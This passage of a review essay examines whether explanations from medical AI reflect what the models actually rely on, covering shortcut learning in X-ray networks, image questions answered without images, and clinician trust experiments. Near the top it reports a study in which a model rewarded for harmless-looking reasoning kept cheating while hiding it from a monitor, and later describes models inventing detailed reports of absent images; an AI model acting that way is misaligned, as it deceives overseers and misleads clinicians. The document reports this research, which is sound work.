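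However, Zhang and colleagues use "faithful" to mean that the reasoning follows the evidence it cites. They did not test whether the evidence determined the answer. A model could choose the two-drug treatment from memory, then find a passage to support it, and might still get full marks on the checklist. Removing the passage, or replacing it with one that gives a different threshold, would help show whether the answer depended on the passage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to satisfy the checklist while still making unsupported claims.

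Training a model on its written reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write such reasoning while continuing to cheat on its tasks. Similarly, if a company trained a medical model to avoid reasons that doctors dislike, "because the patient is 85" could disappear from the explanation while age continued to affect the answer.

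None of the medical studies described here tested the leading models of late 2026. Afolabi and colleagues came closest, testing GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They confirmed the effect of hints but not the effect of position.

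## Medical AI systems found to rely on the wrong evidence

Several medical AI systems have relied on the wrong evidence even though no one planted a hint or changed a patient's age to mislead them. They learned shortcuts because training rewards any cue that predicts the recorded label. The best-known cases are several years old, but researchers documented them well enough to show how each fault was found and whether an explanation helped.

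### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the project in a 2015 paper. A neural network was among the most accurate models. Another program, trained on the same records, produced readable rules, one of which rated patients with asthma as lower risk.

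Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. The rule linking asthma to lower risk was therefore reasonably accurate under existing care, but relying on it to send someone with asthma home would have been dangerous.

Nobody saw this rule in the network itself. The researchers assumed that the network had also learned to treat asthma as lowering a patient's risk, and decided not to use it on patients, partly because they could not tell what else it had learned. By 2015, Caruana and colleagues could display the asthma effect with a type of model in which each finding's effect is plotted as a separate curve, so a doctor can spot a bad pattern and correct it. Importance scores for the network might also have exposed the asthma effect. A list of the three main reasons for a patient's high risk would not have, because asthma lowered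 the predicted risk.

### A pneumonia reader that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to find signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). The network trained on X-rays from both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

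The two training hospitals had very different patients. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of films had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A program that ignored the picture and ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film would have an AUC of 0.861.

That figure is so high because the films with and without pneumonia came mostly from different hospitals. About 91% of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Suppose someone picks one film of each kind at random. In 73% of such pairs (0.91 × 0.80), the pneumonia film is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so the program ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both films come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half right. The total is about 0.86.

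Knowing the hospital doesn't help a network compare two films from the same hospital. When the combined network was tested on each hospital's films separately, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The Indiana result of 0.815 is no worse, although it is based on only 39 cases of pneumonia. The network may therefore have read films about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai and NIH, and the AUC of 0.931 had overstated its ability from the start.

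To test this account, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
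| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network appeared to perform better in internal tests but did worse on data from Indiana.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital a film came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of films from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its heat maps clearly highlighted the metal markers that technicians place in a corner of the film to show left and right, but only once the researchers had subtracted the average across the whole film. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

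A heat map compares regions of an image, so it is poorly suited to showing evidence spread across the whole image. If the pneumonia network identified the hospital from the overall appearance of the X-ray, its own heat map could still have centred on a patch of lung. These maps came from the network that identified hospitals, so they show which cues were available to the pneumonia network, but not which ones it used.

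The researchers also overlooked a cue in their own films until a manual review revealed it. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. A network could therefore identify which of the two an image came from without a single error.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

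Testing in Indiana exposed the hospital shortcut because the cue was useless there. Such testing would be much less likely to expose a network that detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains, since doctors everywhere treat the condition with drains. Zech and colleagues warned that this kind of network might work well at new hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in patients arriving at an emergency department, who have no drain yet and need the diagnosis most.

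Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured this problem in 2020 by recording which chest X-rays showed a drain. Their network had an AUC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall score did not show this difference because most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs contained drains.

A heat map could in principle have revealed that the network was relying on the chest drain rather than the collapsed lung. However, both are on the same side of the chest, so a coarse map might highlight a plausible area in either case.

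### COVID-19 and the markings on the film

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to see what the networks learned. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from scientific publications and websites, while the more than 112,000 X-rays without COVID-19 came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict the label perfectly.

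The networks lost half their predictive performance on films from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler networks and stricter labels, but neither eliminated the drop. They also trained networks on positive and negative films from the same Spanish region, but these networks also did badly on films from elsewhere.

Heat maps helped to show why. Some highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image, and arrows that appeared only in the COVID-19 source. The researchers then edited films to test whether such features affected the predictions. When they gave a film the style of marker more common among COVID-19 patients, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of a film also raised the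 odds, apparently because the two sources had positioned patients differently.

The heat maps in this study were useful and probably faithful on this point, since the edits confirmed that the markers mattered. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, and they give a good argument against relying on external tests alone. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If men had COVID-19 more often than women at both, a network that responded to sex would look accurate at both.

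But the maps worked because researchers examined many of them, knew how the two sources differed and followed up with experiments. A doctor who saw a single map that highlighted the lungs would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The choice of explanation method can also affect what the doctor sees. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* compares two kinds of map for the same network's correct COVID-19 predictions. Grad-CAM consistently marked clinically relevant regions, such as the lower lungs. A finer method marked similar regions, but also breathing tubes, heart monitor wires and annotations. The researchers say only that these features may be shortcuts. They could test whether the network relies on the wires by editing them out of the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

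### Image questions answered without the image

Vision-language models take an image and a question, and produce a written answer. A simple way to look for shortcuts in these models is to leave out the image.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two of Google's Gemini models on six sets of questions, three of them medical, with the images removed. The models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. This somewhat overstates the problem, because some guesses will be correct. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time with images would keep 63% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

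The explanations are more worrying, because the models often described and reasoned from images that nobody had supplied. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those of real images. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing electrocardiograms and skin photographs, its answers included heart attacks and melanomas. A failed upload could therefore produce a detailed report on an image the model never received, and a doctor wouldn't be able to detect the mistake by reading the report.

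Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model, which cannot process images, on a large set of questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the set, it beat all the leading models they tested and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. In 2025, Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft had reported that six leading models, including GPT-5, often chose the right answer without the image.

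Newer models may well read images better than the models tested in such studies, but higher scores on the same questions would not prove it, because a small model can answer many of them from the wording alone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, looked for the clues that make this possible. They examined 7,706 multiple-choice items from six medical question sets and gave 13 configurations of open models different parts of each item. They then selected and repaired 1,000 items to make a harder set of the same name.

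| What the models received | Accuracy on the six sets | Accuracy on MedQA-MM |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and answer options | 62.6% | 26.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |

On the original sets, the image added less than nine percentage points to accuracy. Some of the other clues had nothing to do with medicine. In 306 questions, for example, the correct option was longer or more specific than the rest. Making the options more similar in length and specificity lowered accuracy by 6.6 points.

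But much of the text that helped the models was ordinary clinical history, which doctors are supposed to use. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a cue as a shortcut only if it lets a model bypass what the question is meant to test. The same cue, such as a chest drain, may be a shortcut in one question and the correct finding in another.

The 5.2% accuracy on MedQA-MM is far below what random guessing would give, so the selection probably favoured questions whose text leads models to a wrong answer or to no answer. That would also help explain why the models did slightly better without the question text. MedQA-MM makes text-based shortcuts much less useful, but a low score on it does not measure how well a model reads images in practice.

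Wang and colleagues also compared the evidence models mentioned with the evidence they used. They removed arrows, circles and similar hints from 200 images. Some models had often mentioned these marks in their reasoning but lost little accuracy without them. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, lost 3.6 points. A model may therefore mention an arrow without having relied on it, and may also follow a hint it doesn't mention.

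### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Leaving out the image is unusual, and a model that invents an image when none is present might still use a real one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used a fairer test in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They asked whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, then repeated the question with another patient's X-ray. If only the original X-ray showed the finding, a system that reads X-rays correctly should change its answer.

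One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the finding appeared or disappeared and 13.6% when it stayed the same, so it was responding to something other than the finding. Three other vision-language models responded to the finding, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers when the film showed the opposite.

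Lotfinia and colleagues ran the same test on a simpler system that receives only the image, and it kept 40.5% of its correct answers. Many of the unchanged answers are therefore likely to be ordinary misreadings, and those three systems did not necessarily ignore the film half the time. The systems were not very accurate in any case, scoring between 50% and 73% on 200 balanced cases, compared with 86% and 82% for two radiologists.

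Ordinary accuracy figures could hide this reliance on the wrong evidence. In one group of 452 questions, every film contained the finding in question. A language model that received no images answered 91.8% of these correctly, more than the vision-language models that used the film, because it nearly always answered yes. Confidence did not reveal the problem either, since the vision-language models that used the film were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the region radiologists had marked.

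### Changing only the patient's sex or race

Models that read only text can also respond to details that should not matter. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 on 50 cases written so that the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. Each model was asked for the five most likely diagnoses. When only the sex changed, at least one diagnosis on the list changed in 58% to 78% of cases.

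Some of these differences would probably also appear between two runs with the same sex, since the lists for men and women overlapped less as the researchers raised the setting that controls randomness. Still, when the researchers left out the patient's sex and let ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) decline to guess it, the model declined every time. Yet its lists of diagnoses differed between men and women more often than any other model's. A user who saw only that it declined to guess could wrongly conclude that a patient's sex had little effect on its diagnoses.

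In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a sentence about the patient's race and sex to 150 exam questions, and six models changed 20.3% of their answers. The study of removed reasons used the same models and questions, and some answers there changed when the same question was asked again. MedGemma is the clearest case, since it changed 16.0% of its answers here and would change at least 4% if asked again. But the added sentence sometimes contradicted the case, for example by describing a 45-year-old before a question about a newborn. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues therefore call this a stress test, and it can't show how much race or sex alone affected the answers.

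### One explanation or a thousand

A developer who compares thousands of explanations may notice that they keep highlighting the same corner of the image. A doctor usually sees one explanation for one patient, often in a case where the shortcut and the signs of disease lead to the same diagnosis. A method that helps developers find shortcuts can therefore falsely reassure doctors.

Testing a network at other hospitals or editing its inputs can reveal that it relies on the wrong evidence, even when its explanation looks reasonable. But an external test misses a cue that the new hospital shares, and an edit tests only a cue that someone has thought of. Researchers can use heat maps to find cues to edit, as they did for the COVID-19 networks. Recording details such as drains or scanner types helps with cues that a heat map cannot separate from the disease.

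These cases do not show how common shortcuts are in products now on sale. Researchers are more likely to publish a striking failure than an audit that found nothing, and many of the systems were prototypes. Zech and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks for their studies, and the pneumonia risk network never guided patients' care. Some results were also reassuring. Zech and colleagues' networks trained at only one hospital did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained, though the Indiana sample was small.

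A network's use of a shortcut also doesn't prove that an explanation of its output was unfaithful. A heat map that highlights a chest drain or a metal token may accurately show what a bad network relies on. The reports on missing images, however, described evidence that did not exist.

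## Experiments on how explanations change clinicians' decisions

A faithful heat map can reveal that a model used a shortcut, but this protects a patient only if the clinician notices the shortcut and stops relying on the model's advice. Researchers have tested whether clinicians do this, mostly with written cases and stored scans.

### More trust and better-placed trust

In a typical experiment, clinicians judge cases without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus an explanation. The researchers know the correct diagnoses and make sure that some of the AI's advice is wrong, so they can count how often clinicians accept wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance).

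An explanation that simply makes clinicians more inclined to agree will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance. It can still improve average accuracy. Suppose a program gives yes-or-no advice that is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a clinician who rejects wrong advice gets the case right:

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Right decisions in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 30% | 70 |
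| Explanation that makes all advice more convincing | 80% | 40% | 76 |
| Explanation that helps to tell right advice from wrong | 80% | 20% | 80 |

In the second row, the clinician is no better at telling right advice from wrong, because the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 40 points. She makes more right decisions only because the program is usually right. If it were right half the time, she would make 70 right decisions with or without this explanation. Only the third row shows better-placed trust, and detecting it requires separate results for right and wrong advice.

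### A biased model whose heat maps showed the bias

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published one of the largest experiments of this kind in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read up to nine cases of acute respiratory failure, which included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was in each case that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. As MDedge reports, the first two cases came without AI, the next six with AI predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

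In three of the six AI cases, the predictions came from a model trained to be reasonably accurate, and in the other three from a systematically biased model, which makes errors for a whole group of patients. The trial registration, reproduced by MedPath, lists three biased models, one for each disease. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one of them predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw heat maps.

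The researchers had trained the biased pneumonia model to predict age, then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps marked signs of age, such as low bone density, in areas outside the lungs. The maps therefore seem to have faithfully shown the model's main fault, its reliance on signs of age.

Without AI, clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. Adding the reported changes to that baseline gives these results:

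| | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference, calculated from unrounded figures, was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may have had no effect, or they may have recovered almost two-thirds of the lost accuracy. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been more accurate without the biased model.

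Clinicians who saw heat maps were also slightly more accurate when the model was sound, but the gain of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with the baseline. This order would not have affected the comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw them.

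Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Some of those who were not put on their guard by a mark on the bones may not have known that a mark outside the lungs was a warning about the model. Others may have blamed the heat map. Heat maps are often coarse, so a doctor who sees colour over a collarbone could reasonably assume that the map was imprecise and the prediction was still sound. Saporta and colleagues described the same ambiguity when they compared heat maps with radiologists' outlines.

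*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) suggests that doctors may not look to explanations for signs that AI advice is unsafe. Nineteen intensive care physicians in a simulation suite decided on a prescription, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with an explanation, and then decided again. They looked significantly more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they probably noticed that something was wrong. But they did not look appreciably more at any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe. They may have compared the recommendation directly with what they knew about the drug and the patient, a sensible check that doesn't require an explanation.

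Physicians can have trouble with wrong advice even when no misleading explanation accompanies it. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* reports that physicians in its experiment could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. Part of the loss in Jabbour and colleagues' study is therefore likely to be a general effect of bad advice.

### Doctors who could see a faithfulness score

Clinicians normally have no measure of how faithful an explanation is. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) gave such a measure to 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to see whether they would use it. The participants had to decide whether to recommend or reject a series of image-recognition models.

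Each heat map came with a score between 0 and 1. An explanation can serve as a simple model of the network's behaviour near a particular image, and the score is the proportion of slightly altered versions of that image for which this model gives the same or nearly the same output as the network. An explanation with a score of 0.95 predicts the network's behaviour well, while one with a score of 0.05 hardly predicts it at all.

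The researchers made up both the models and the explanations. They drew the highlighted regions by hand, marking either a clearly relevant area or a clearly irrelevant one, and gave each map a very high or very low faithfulness score. This produced all four combinations of faithful or unfaithful with plausible or implausible. They told participants that every model was 97% accurate and that each image involved a different model.

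One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which the doctors could do and the students mostly could not. Participants' recommendations ran from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much each change in the explanation raised the average:

| Change in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| From irrelevant to relevant area, high score | 1.81 | 0.23 |
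| From irrelevant to relevant area, low score | 1.11 | 0.00 |
| From low to high score, relevant area | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| From low to high score, irrelevant area | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Only the first two results for doctors were statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the 36 tests they had run. The most worrying result is in the second row, where doctors were much more willing to recommend the model when the map marked the right part of the lung. The marked area should hardly have mattered, because both maps had a faithfulness score of 0.05 and so gave little information about the network. One doctor wrote that seeing the heat map over a known abnormality was "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score.

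To check whether this was specific to doctors, the researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male from female monarch butterflies. The students then behaved as the doctors had with X-rays, recommending models that highlighted the relevant part of the wing. A little knowledge of what the right evidence looks like seems to be enough to distract people from whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

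Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the support for this is weak. The score had a significant effect on laypeople in only one of four tests, and in neither of the tests with X-rays. The results also don't establish that doctors ignored the score. When the map marked a relevant area, a high score raised their recommendations by 0.82, a sizeable effect that narrowly missed the strict significance threshold. A doctor who rejects a model because a faithful map shows it using the wrong area is using the explanation well. The failure occurs when a map reassures a doctor despite a low faithfulness score.

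### True statements attached to wrong advice

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) measured decisions about patients in *Fool Me Once?*, whereas Han and colleagues had asked people to judge models. In the 2024 study, 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays. All had some training in reading chest X-rays, but none were specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, software suggested one abnormality, such as pneumonia or fluid in the lungs, and the participant said whether it was absent, maybe present or definitely present. The software was right 70% of the time.

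Each participant read 20 films with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with written reasons and 20 with both. Three experienced radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. These ratings measure medical accuracy, so they don't show whether an explanation matched what the network computed.

Across all the films, the four conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy. Differences appeared when the researchers separated correct from incorrect advice, and good from poor explanations.

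When the advice was right, a medically accurate explanation tended to improve decisions and an inaccurate one tended to worsen them. When the advice was wrong, the effect tended to reverse, because inaccurate explanations helped people notice the error and accurate ones made them more likely to agree with it. In one case, the software wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, and the radiologists had rated its explanations highly. Participants who saw an explanation were more likely to accept the suggestion than those who saw none.

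An explanation can be accurate even when its conclusion is wrong, because many diseases look alike. For example, written reasons for diagnosing a bleed might correctly describe hazy patches in both lungs when the patient has an infection. A reader who confirms that the patches are there may then feel more confident in the diagnosis, even though either disease could cause them. Similarly, Zain and colleagues' heat maps often marked a real abnormality under the wrong label.

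Written reasons were the most persuasive. When the software's advice was wrong, participants who had only written reasons were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who had heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who had both. When the advice was wrong but the written reasons for it were fairly accurate, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the software than when they had no explanation. Overall, participants accepted 67.3% of suggestions that came with written reasons alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

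On average, participants also liked written reasons best and heat maps least, ranking heat maps below no explanation. They estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written reasons, although all the models were equally accurate.

When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, people did best with heat maps and written reasons together. Their accuracy was 7.1 points higher than with written reasons alone and 4.5 points higher than with heat maps alone. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people could combine the two to work out whether the AI was right. For example, a doctor who reads about a patch in the left lower lung but sees the heat map highlight the right shoulder has a reason for doubt that neither explanation alone would have given her. In practice, though, hospitals will also see cases where explanation and advice do not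 match. In those cases, people did 4.9 points worse with heat maps than with no explanation, and probably did worse with the combination too.

### Marks on brain scans

Some experiments have found clearer benefits. One of the most recent, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, is a trial of software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Yesil (2026) summarises its results in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes what is evidently an earlier version of the study.

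Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, including trainees and physicians from other specialties, each reviewed 50 scans in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with only a prediction, and once with a prediction and marks on the scan. The AI advice was right for 80% of the scans.

Correct advice with marks raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI. A reader who gets 80% of scans right unaided would then get about 88% right. Because this figure compares marked advice with no advice, it includes the benefit of receiving the right answer as well as any benefit of the marks. However, Gaube and colleagues report that marked advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed. Readers also felt more confident, but they did not read the scans significantly faster, perhaps because they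 spent time checking the marks.

The trial's main conclusion is that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. This finding is useful because some studies look only at whether people accept wrong advice, and a doctor who dismisses a correct warning about a bleed may miss the bleed. However, the balance depends partly on how often the software is right. If it makes 40 right and 10 wrong predictions, a reader who rejects 10% of the right ones and accepts 30% of the wrong ones makes four errors from under-reliance and three from over-reliance. If the software were right half the time, the same rates would produce 2.5 errors from under-reliance and 7.5 from over-reliance.

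Another brain-scan study, Novak (2026), tested a commercial tool that lists abnormalities and marks them on the relevant slices. Thirty readers from four NHS trusts, including radiologists, emergency clinicians and radiographers, read 150 scans without the tool and again with it at least two weeks later. The share of critical abnormalities they detected rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, but the share of normal scans they correctly cleared fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. That trade-off would be easy to accept in this set of scans, about two-thirds of which were abnormal, but it would produce many more extra false alarms in a department where most scans are normal. The study didn't test the tool's predictions without the marks, so it can't show how much the marks contributed.

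Earlier experiments with X-rays had mixed results. Kayser and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Susanne Gaube and others in which visual explanations improved the diagnoses of physicians who were not specialists in the task. They also cite a 2023 study by Tang and colleagues in which maps showing the location of lung nodules did not improve performance. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a third experiment, in which radiologists with heat maps were more accurate than those without but overruled the model less often when it was wrong. This resembles the second row of the invented example, where an explanation improves accuracy by making all advice more convincing.

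In 2024, Tirtha Chanda and colleagues reported on a system that explained its melanoma diagnoses by naming the features dermatologists look for and marking where it found them. Dermatologists trusted this system more than one without explanations and were more confident in their diagnoses, but they were not significantly more accurate than with predictions alone.

### Why the results differ

The type of task probably explains part of the difference. A reader can usually see a bleed on a brain scan once someone points to it. A mark showing where to look is therefore useful even if it has nothing to do with how the network reached its answer, because the reader can judge whether there is blood there. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians had to weigh three possible causes of breathing failure, and a marked region on the X-ray could not settle the question for them, since a patch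 of fluid might fit more than one.

The marks on brain scans are arguably part of the answer, since "there is a bleed here" is a more precise claim about the patient than "there is a bleed". A heat map over a chest X-ray is instead a claim about the network. Clinicians are well trained to check claims about the patient.

Expertise also matters, but its effect varies. Less experienced readers have more to gain from a hint about where to look. In the brain-scan trial, marking the advice increased its perceived usefulness more for them than for the radiologists. But they may also be less able to tell when the mark is wrong. In Han and colleagues' study, however, expertise led people to overlook the faithfulness score.

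The experiments also used different kinds of wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues' biased model was wrong for a reason that appeared only in the map. Some of the wrong advice in Kayser and colleagues' study came with explanations containing obvious medical mistakes, which readers could catch. An average over all wrong advice may therefore look reassuring if most of the errors are easy to catch.

The study of lung nodules shows that explanations don't always help, even when doctors can check them by looking for a nodule where the map has marked one. The benefit may depend on whether doctors would have missed the abnormality without help, and on how often the map marks the wrong place.

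### Trust and understanding that clinicians report

Many studies ask clinicians what they think of an explanation without testing whether it improves their decisions. One of the larger ones, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), compared three types of explanation among 39 nurses and physicians. The explanations came from a neural network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. It uses 55 pieces of information, such as heart rate and oxygen supply, recorded over time.

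For each of five artificial patients, the clinicians saw importance scores, a counterfactual showing which values would have lowered the predicted risk, and a rule listing conditions that were enough for the prediction. They rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement):

| | Importance scores | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
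| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The statements in the table are paraphrases. Importance scores did best on all three, and Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize them. The differences are small and mainly concern how clinicians felt. The model rated all five patients as high-risk, and the study did not include deliberately wrong predictions. It therefore shows that explanations increased trust, but not whether they did so where trust was warranted.

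Clinicians' reports of how well they understand a neural network are an even weaker guide, because clinicians have no obvious way to discover that they have misunderstood it. Kayser and colleagues cite a 2020 non-medical study by Peter Hase and others, in which people's preferences among explanations did not match how well they could predict a model's behaviour. In the eye-tracking experiment, physicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they had looked at it.

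Besides asking for opinions, Brown and colleagues had the clinicians rank, before and after each explanation, the five findings that they thought best indicated that the patient was in danger. On average, the clinicians changed the ranking of 0.68 findings per explanation. This is good evidence that explanations influence clinical thinking. But the explanations described what moved the network's output, and the clinicians were asked about the patient, so some of them evidently treated information about the network as information about the patient. If the network had relied on a shortcut, its importance scores could have led them to make the same mistake.

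The clinicians also preferred brevity. Thirty of the 39 wanted to see only the few most important findings, even though the network used 55.

Interviews help explain why importance scores are popular. Haas and colleagues showed 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany three explanations of one prediction from a program that estimates the risk that heart failure will suddenly worsen. Twelve ranked the SHAP chart first. They liked its bars and colours, and ten said that it agreed with their own assessment. The chart gave most weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, and one cardiologist said "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". The program was trained on only 173 records, and Haas and colleagues warn that it is not adequate for real use. The chart would have matched a cardiologist's guess just as well if the program had predicted poorly which patients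 were about to get worse.

Clinicians were not always satisfied with explanations they agreed with. The rule-based explanation named just two blood values, and an internist complained that he did not need the AI to repeat what he already knew. Six participants at first misread the counterfactual explanations, taking three separate "what if" scenarios for one patient's results over time, although the researchers had briefly explained each format. A cardiologist also worried that a scenario with higher haemoglobin could prompt someone to give an unnecessary transfusion.

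Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, studied five psychologists at an online clinic in Denmark as they tried out a program that uses questionnaire answers to recommend treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The researchers describe the psychologists' growing trust as a journey in which they first considered what they might gain from the program, then tried to make sense of its reasoning, weighed up the risks and finally decided when they would rely on it.

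Kelly and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing that a program's reasoning fits one's expectations, from extrinsic trust, which comes from evidence about its performance. The explanations mainly produced intrinsic trust, which is well placed only if the displayed reasoning is the program's own. This was safer to assume here than with most neural networks, because the researchers had built the program to work with familiar questionnaire scores. The psychologists also asked for continuing data on the program's performance. They would have relied on it only for low-risk work such as screening before an interview, with a separate alert for suicide risk.

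With one of the four invented patients, the explanation worked the way supporters of such explanations hope. The man was afraid of bridges and heights, but his total questionnaire scores were low, so most of the psychologists found the case hard to assess. The program recommended treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed to his answer to a question about having a phobia. One psychologist said "Oh, didn't see that". The answer was in the record and relevant to the choice of treatment, so she could have checked it and acted on it even if she had distrusted the program completely.

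### Checking the patient and checking the model

The phobia answer and the marks on brain scans helped because clinicians could compare them with the record or the image. Clinicians can tell from such checks whether a stated finding is missing or medically irrelevant, but not whether the model used it.

The counterfactuals that Brown and colleagues and Haas and colleagues tested come closest to showing what the model computes, since each one shows what the model would output for different input values. But a clinician who reads them as treatment suggestions is using them to reason about the patient rather than the model.

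Suppose a program like Jabbour and colleagues' biased model gives an 82-year-old a high probability of pneumonia, and the heat map marks a shadow at the base of the lung. The doctor sees the shadow on the film and agrees that it suggests pneumonia. This gives her good grounds for treating the patient, but not for thinking that the program's rating depended on the shadow. When the program gives the same rating to the next 82-year-old, whose lungs are clear, she will have learned from the first case to trust it.

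## Arguments and rules on what explanations medicine should require

Researchers disagree about how medicine should protect doctors from this false reassurance. Some would reject any model that needs a separate explanation. Others would replace explanations with more thorough testing, keep post-hoc explanations for limited purposes, or require evidence about the computation itself. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend towards one.

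### Models that need no separate explanation

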